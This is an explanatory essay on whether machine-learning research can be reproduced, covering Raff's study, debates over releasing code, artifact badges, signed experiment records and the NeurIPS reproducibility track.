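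A paper passed if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For large speed-ups he required only the right order of magnitude, so a paper that claimed a 700-fold speed-up could pass if he measured 300-fold. When a paper compared several methods, his version had to give nearly the same ranking. As a last resort, he accepted numbers within 10% of the published ones.

He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. He also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with success. Readability had the strongest association. He measured it by how many times he had to read the paper before he could write the program, and he succeeded with every paper that needed only one reading. He also succeeded more often with papers that stated their hyperparameters, and less often with papers that had many equations per page.

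Whether the authors had released code made no significant difference (p = 0.213), but that doesn't rule out a link. Raff's exclusion rule may also have distorted the comparison. He was presumably most tempted to look at the authors' code when he couldn't reproduce a paper without it, and each time he looked, the rule removed a likely failure from the group with code.

Raff was much more likely to reproduce a paper when its authors answered his questions. He wrote to authors about 50 papers and got replies about 26. He reproduced 22 of those 26, but only one of the other 24. The 50 papers were harder than average, since he reproduced 46% of them and 68% of the rest. A failed attempt without a reply doesn't mean that the paper is wrong, because replies often supplied a detail he was missing.

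Raff wrote that he had rarely suspected a paper's results were false. He blamed most failures on unclear notation, missing steps, unstated settings and formulas he had to derive himself. One paper took him four and a half years, on and off. He called his success rate a lower bound in *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*, an article about the study in The Gradient, since specialists might succeed where he had failed.

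One person did all the work in the study, and he never managed to reproduce a paper that needed a cluster of computers, although he had access to one. This seriously limits how well the study applies to today's AI, because many of the best-known recent results need a cluster. But for smaller experiments, a reader with time still has a decent chance of checking the result another way if the released code doesn't run.

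### The case against relying on code

Raff later argued in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (Raff and Farris, 2022) that emphasizing code can do harm. Conferences ask reviewers to note whether a submission includes code, and Raff and Farris say reviewers often take a "yes" as a sign that the work is reproducible. Their premise is that a result people can get only with the authors' own program is "at best, ineffective science", because nobody has understood what makes it work.

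Raff and Farris's main example is word2vec, an influential 2013 method that turns each word into a list of numbers. Researchers studied it by running the released program or translating it into other programming languages. It took six years for anyone to publicly document that the program's steps differ from those described in the paper. Raff and Farris argue that if the code had never been released, other people's failed attempts to reproduce the method would have forced the authors to correct the paper.

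They also discuss Adam, an algorithm widely used to train neural networks. Many people have written working versions from the paper, so the code did no harm in this case. But neither the paper nor the code explains how the authors chose the default settings. Those defaults turned out to work poorly for some networks, and subfields adjusted them in different ways.

Raff and Farris call the result a moral hazard. Authors can leave awkward details out of the text because the code contains them, and reviewers can see that the code runs without checking that it does what the paper describes. They think reading the code doesn't make up for a missing explanation, because people find code harder to understand than clear prose.

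One objection is that someone could document the mismatch in word2vec only because the code was public. Without the code, frustrated researchers might have dropped a useful method or published a dozen variants under one name. Raff and Farris admit that they have no good evidence about what would have happened and aren't sure how to design an experiment to test this. They also don't want authors to withhold code in general.

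Others see shared code as the starting point for checking a result. Barba (2022), in *Defining the role of open source software in research reproducibility*, calls sharing data, code and environment a prerequisite for retracing how a result came about. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey focused on high-performance computing, calls reproducibility "impossible" without shared code and data. Raff's 162 successes show that this is false if reproducibility includes reimplementation, but it is close to true if reproducibility means rerunning the same experiment.

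In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023), the statistician David Donoho writes that when authors share only part of their code and leave the rest to the text, people who try to reproduce the work run into undocumented steps and unreported choices. Raff lists much the same reasons for failure. Both sides are partly right, because a paper needs enough detail for a reader to rebuild the method, and code that runs settles whatever the text leaves ambiguous.

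### How much belief a crash should cost

Some invented numbers show how much a crash should count. Suppose that 80 of every 100 papers are sound, meaning that their main claim is true. The code fails to run for 50% of the sound papers and for 70% of the unsound ones. That makes 40 failures among the sound papers and 14 among the others, so the overall failure rate is 54%, close to what Olszewski and colleagues found in security. The chance that a paper is sound, given that its code failed, is:

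(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.40 / 0.54 ≈ 0.74

The crash lowers belief that the paper is sound from 80% to 74%. If the code had run, belief would have risen to 87% (40 out of 46). Neither change is large, because sound and unsound papers fail at fairly similar rates.

How strongly a failure counts against a paper depends on the ratio between the two failure rates. If code fails half the time whether or not the paper is right, a failure is no evidence. If code from sound papers almost never failed, a single failure would be strong evidence against the paper. The next table keeps the 80% starting point and varies the circumstances. All of its rates are also invented.

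| What happened | Failure rate, sound papers | Failure rate, unsound papers | Belief after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A library changed years after publication | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| An outsider tried an ordinary release | 50% | 70% | 74% |
| A skilled tester tried a new release that came with a container | 10% | 30% | 57% |
| The authors tried for a month and couldn't get it to run | 5% | 40% | 33% |

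A reader should find out why the code failed before judging the paper, because a failure should lower confidence more when there are fewer innocent explanations for it. A missing library is weak evidence of a problem with the paper. A repository that has everything except the script for the main result is more worrying, because the authors must once have had that script.

The result also depends on how likely the reader thought the claim was to begin with. With the same 50% and 70%, a reader who gave a surprising claim only even odds would end up at 42%. Several bad signs together should count for more than one, but for less than if they were independent, because they can share a cause. For example, the student who wrote the code may have left the group, which alone can explain both a broken release and an unanswered email.

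Nobody seems to have compared the failure rates of papers with working code and papers with broken code. The AAAI 2025 study found more success with papers that shared code, and Raff found no clear link, but both only compared papers with and without code. Fraud probably explains much less broken code than haste does. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) cites an analysis of surveys in which about 2% of scientists admitted to having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once, though people under-report their own misconduct.

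### Where broken code does harm anyway

Broken code can cause serious problems for other researchers even if the paper is entirely correct. AI papers normally compare a new method with earlier ones, called baselines. Suppose a new method scores 84 on a standard test, and the best earlier method has a published score of 81 but its code crashes. The researchers behind the new method could copy the 81, although it may come from a different split of the data. They could write their own version of the old method, but they have little reason to tune it as carefully as their own. Or they could leave it out of the comparison, but reviewers may object.

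Careless comparisons have misled whole areas of research. Raff and colleagues give the example of metric learning, in which a network learns to judge how similar two things are. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim showed in 2020 that researchers had changed other parts of the system along with the part they were promoting, which made the gains look much bigger than they were. It is hard to change one part at a time in a baseline that doesn't run, though broken code wasn't the cause in this case.

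Broken baselines also waste time. If 20 groups each lose a week to the same baseline, its authors might have saved them 20 weeks of work by spending a day testing the code on a clean machine.

Hicsonmez and colleagues call record scores published without code "toxic", because reviewers may reject new methods that fall short of a number nobody can check. Some of the team's colleagues have stopped comparing their work with any paper that lacks code. The team considers this too strict and suggests that authors put results with checked experiments or available code in a separate part of their tables.

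Benchmarks are a special case because the program is the contribution. If a benchmark doesn't run, the paper has failed to deliver what it promised. Even a benchmark that runs may give scores that nobody can compare. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that several papers report scores for commercial models without the date of the test, so a reader can't tell which version of the model produced them. The audit was one person's check of twelve papers, so it can't show how common this is.

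Code that doesn't run matters most for safety evaluations, because people use the scores to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If outsiders can't run the test, they have to trust the developer's reported result and can't apply the same test to the next model. Chu and colleagues got code to run for 21 of 31 safety-benchmark papers, so outsiders can't easily repeat the other ten tests.

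A half-broken safety test can be worse than one that crashes. Suppose a program sends a model 500 prompts designed to trick it into giving dangerous advice, and counts the harmful answers. If an outdated library garbles 200 of the prompts and the model gives confused replies, the program counts those 200 replies as safe. The model then looks safer than it is, and the output shows no sign of a problem.

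Working code matters most when a paper's main contribution is a reusable tool, such as a testing platform, and the NeurIPS (2026) track for evaluations and datasets requires it at submission in those cases. For a new benchmark design, the conference only "strongly" encourages code, and authors who leave it out must explain why.

### What a badge certifies

Artifact evaluation, the oldest of the remedies, began in 2011 at ESEC/FSE, a software-engineering conference, according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (Rani and Rossow, 2026). ACM's "functional" and "reusable" badges certify that the code is documented, complete and able to run. Keita and Homan point out that this shows the code can produce results, but not that it produced the ones in the paper. Authors could submit a working program and report numbers from a luckier run. The "reproduced" badge comes closer to showing that the code produced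 the paper's results, because the reviewers obtain them themselves.

At most conferences, evaluation is optional and happens after acceptance, so authors with broken code can choose not to apply. Where evaluation seems to help, as at ACSAC, the month of repairs probably helps more than the badge, and repairs take volunteers a lot of time.

Volunteers also take a risk when they run strangers' code. Rani and Rossow scanned 1,388 releases from the top four security conferences, and their tools flagged 132,431 possible weaknesses. About 45% of the findings the two reviewed were relevant to security. One program inserted an address typed by the user into a system command. That is harmless in a laboratory, but if somebody built the program into an online service, an attacker could use it to run commands on the server. A badge is no assurance that code is safe. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to run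 submitted code only in a container, a virtual machine or a cloud machine cut off from the network.

Containers would help evaluators and later readers more directly. They also make a failure more informative because they remove the most common innocent explanation, as in the third row of the table of invented rates. But a frozen container preserves old security holes along with old libraries. Rani and Rossow's tools found dependencies with known vulnerabilities in 605 of the 1,388 releases. Raff and colleagues add that most such proposals are made without testing whether they improve reproducibility.

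### Checking results before acceptance

If conferences ran code before deciding on papers, authors would have a strong reason to make it work, but testing would be expensive. SAI's median estimate for a complete rerun of an ICML oral paper was about $8,900. At that price, rerunning 1,000 such papers would cost around $9 million, and the actual total would be higher because a few papers cost far more. Conferences would also pay to test many papers they later reject.

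Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a much less demanding check in *Position*. Authors would submit their training logs, and reviewers would compare them with the paper. At a second level, authors would also submit the model's predictions and the script that scores them, and one reviewer would run the script. Five experienced reviewers tried this. A short script took them about five minutes, and a longer one took 45 minutes to an hour.

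These checks would catch mistakes in calculating or copying a score, but not a dishonest author who forged the predictions or a model that had seen the test answers during training. They also wouldn't show that the training code runs, so a paper could pass both levels even if its released code crashes.

Conferences have started to try fuller checks. STAI-X 2026 made publication depend on them, though with only 36 papers. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* describes how MLSys, a larger conference on machine-learning systems, also had agents check code in 2026, let the authors respond or repair the code, and then had the agents check again. For some papers, the agents read the authors' training logs because repeating the training would have taken too much computing.

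Some researchers object to requiring code at all. *Position* summarises Chris Drummond's argument that reproducibility isn't essential to science, that misconduct has little impact, and that compulsory code would mean judging papers only by narrow technical criteria. He has a point about criteria, because a tidy program can support a dull or mistaken idea, but reviewers can consider working code without letting it decide everything. Companies raise a more practical objection, which is that many of them can't publish their programs. ASIACCS, a security conference, requires code but accepts a valid reason for leaving it out. Nobody evaluated the code it received for 2026.

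### Signed records of experiments

Even with badges and reruns, nobody can tell whether the released code produced the published numbers. To address this, Keita and Homan proposed in May 2026 that conferences require "nonrepudiable" results. An independent party would sign a record of each experiment, which the authors could not later alter or deny.

Keita and Homan have built a tool for this called K-Veritas. The author types "kveritas run" before the usual command. While the experiment runs, the tool records what the program prints and samples processor and graphics chip activity every second. It also computes hashes of the source files, which are short codes that change if anyone edits a single character. At the end, it reduces everything to one 64-character code and sends only that code, not the data, to an outside server. The server signs the code with a key the author never sees, and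 anyone can check the signature later.

One published record covers the training of a small language model with 15 million parameters. The run took 2 hours and 23 minutes on a single graphics chip. The record also gives the final loss and shows that this was the only attempt under the tool. With a record like that, authors could no longer say that the released code was merely similar to the code they had used, because comparing the hashes would show whether the two were identical.

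Keita and Homan acknowledge the tool's limits. Authors can run experiments outside it and record only the best one, and somebody who controls the operating system can feed it false readings. It also can't tell a good experiment from a bad one, so a flawed test would still get a valid signature. They respond that cheating now takes only a text editor, while with the tool it would take a real computation or a compromised operating system.

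Keita and Homan also consider objections about power and secrecy. A single server that signs everybody's results would have a lot of influence over what counts as science, so they want several independent servers, with signatures that inform reviewers without binding them. Companies could submit a minimal record that doesn't reveal their hardware. They expect it to take three to eight years before conferences could require records.

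The proposal deserves a trial, but it addresses trust in the numbers more than the everyday problem of running someone else's code. A signed record proves that the code ran once for its authors. The tool also saves a copy of the source files, which helps, but a stranger would still need the data, the libraries and suitable hardware. Testing the code on a clean machine before release would probably do more to help others run it, with less effort.

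### A place to publish the checks

In 2022, Raff and Farris asked conferences to create special tracks for research on reproducibility, so that people who check results get credit. NeurIPS has now done so by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018 as an exercise in repeating published experiments, an official track of its 2026 conference. The organisers write in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) that a paper is never simply reproducible or not, and that a careful but failed attempt to reproduce a result is as valuable as a confirmation.

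NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) invites studies of papers published since 2025. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must first accept a study, and a committee then checks that it suits the track. The conference strongly recommends that authors archive their code but doesn't require it, even for this track.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, which are due to be presented by their authors in Sydney on 10 December. Most re-examine a single earlier paper, and in two cases two teams re-examined the same one. Iversen and colleagues won the best-paper award for their audit of NeurIPS code.

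Sixteen studies can check only a small part of a field whose five biggest conferences accepted nearly 18,000 papers in 2025. The journal's review also takes time, so a study may appear after other researchers have built on the result it questions. The track is mainly useful as an incentive. A student who spends three months finding that a well-known method doesn't work as described can now present that at NeurIPS, which makes people more likely to do such work.
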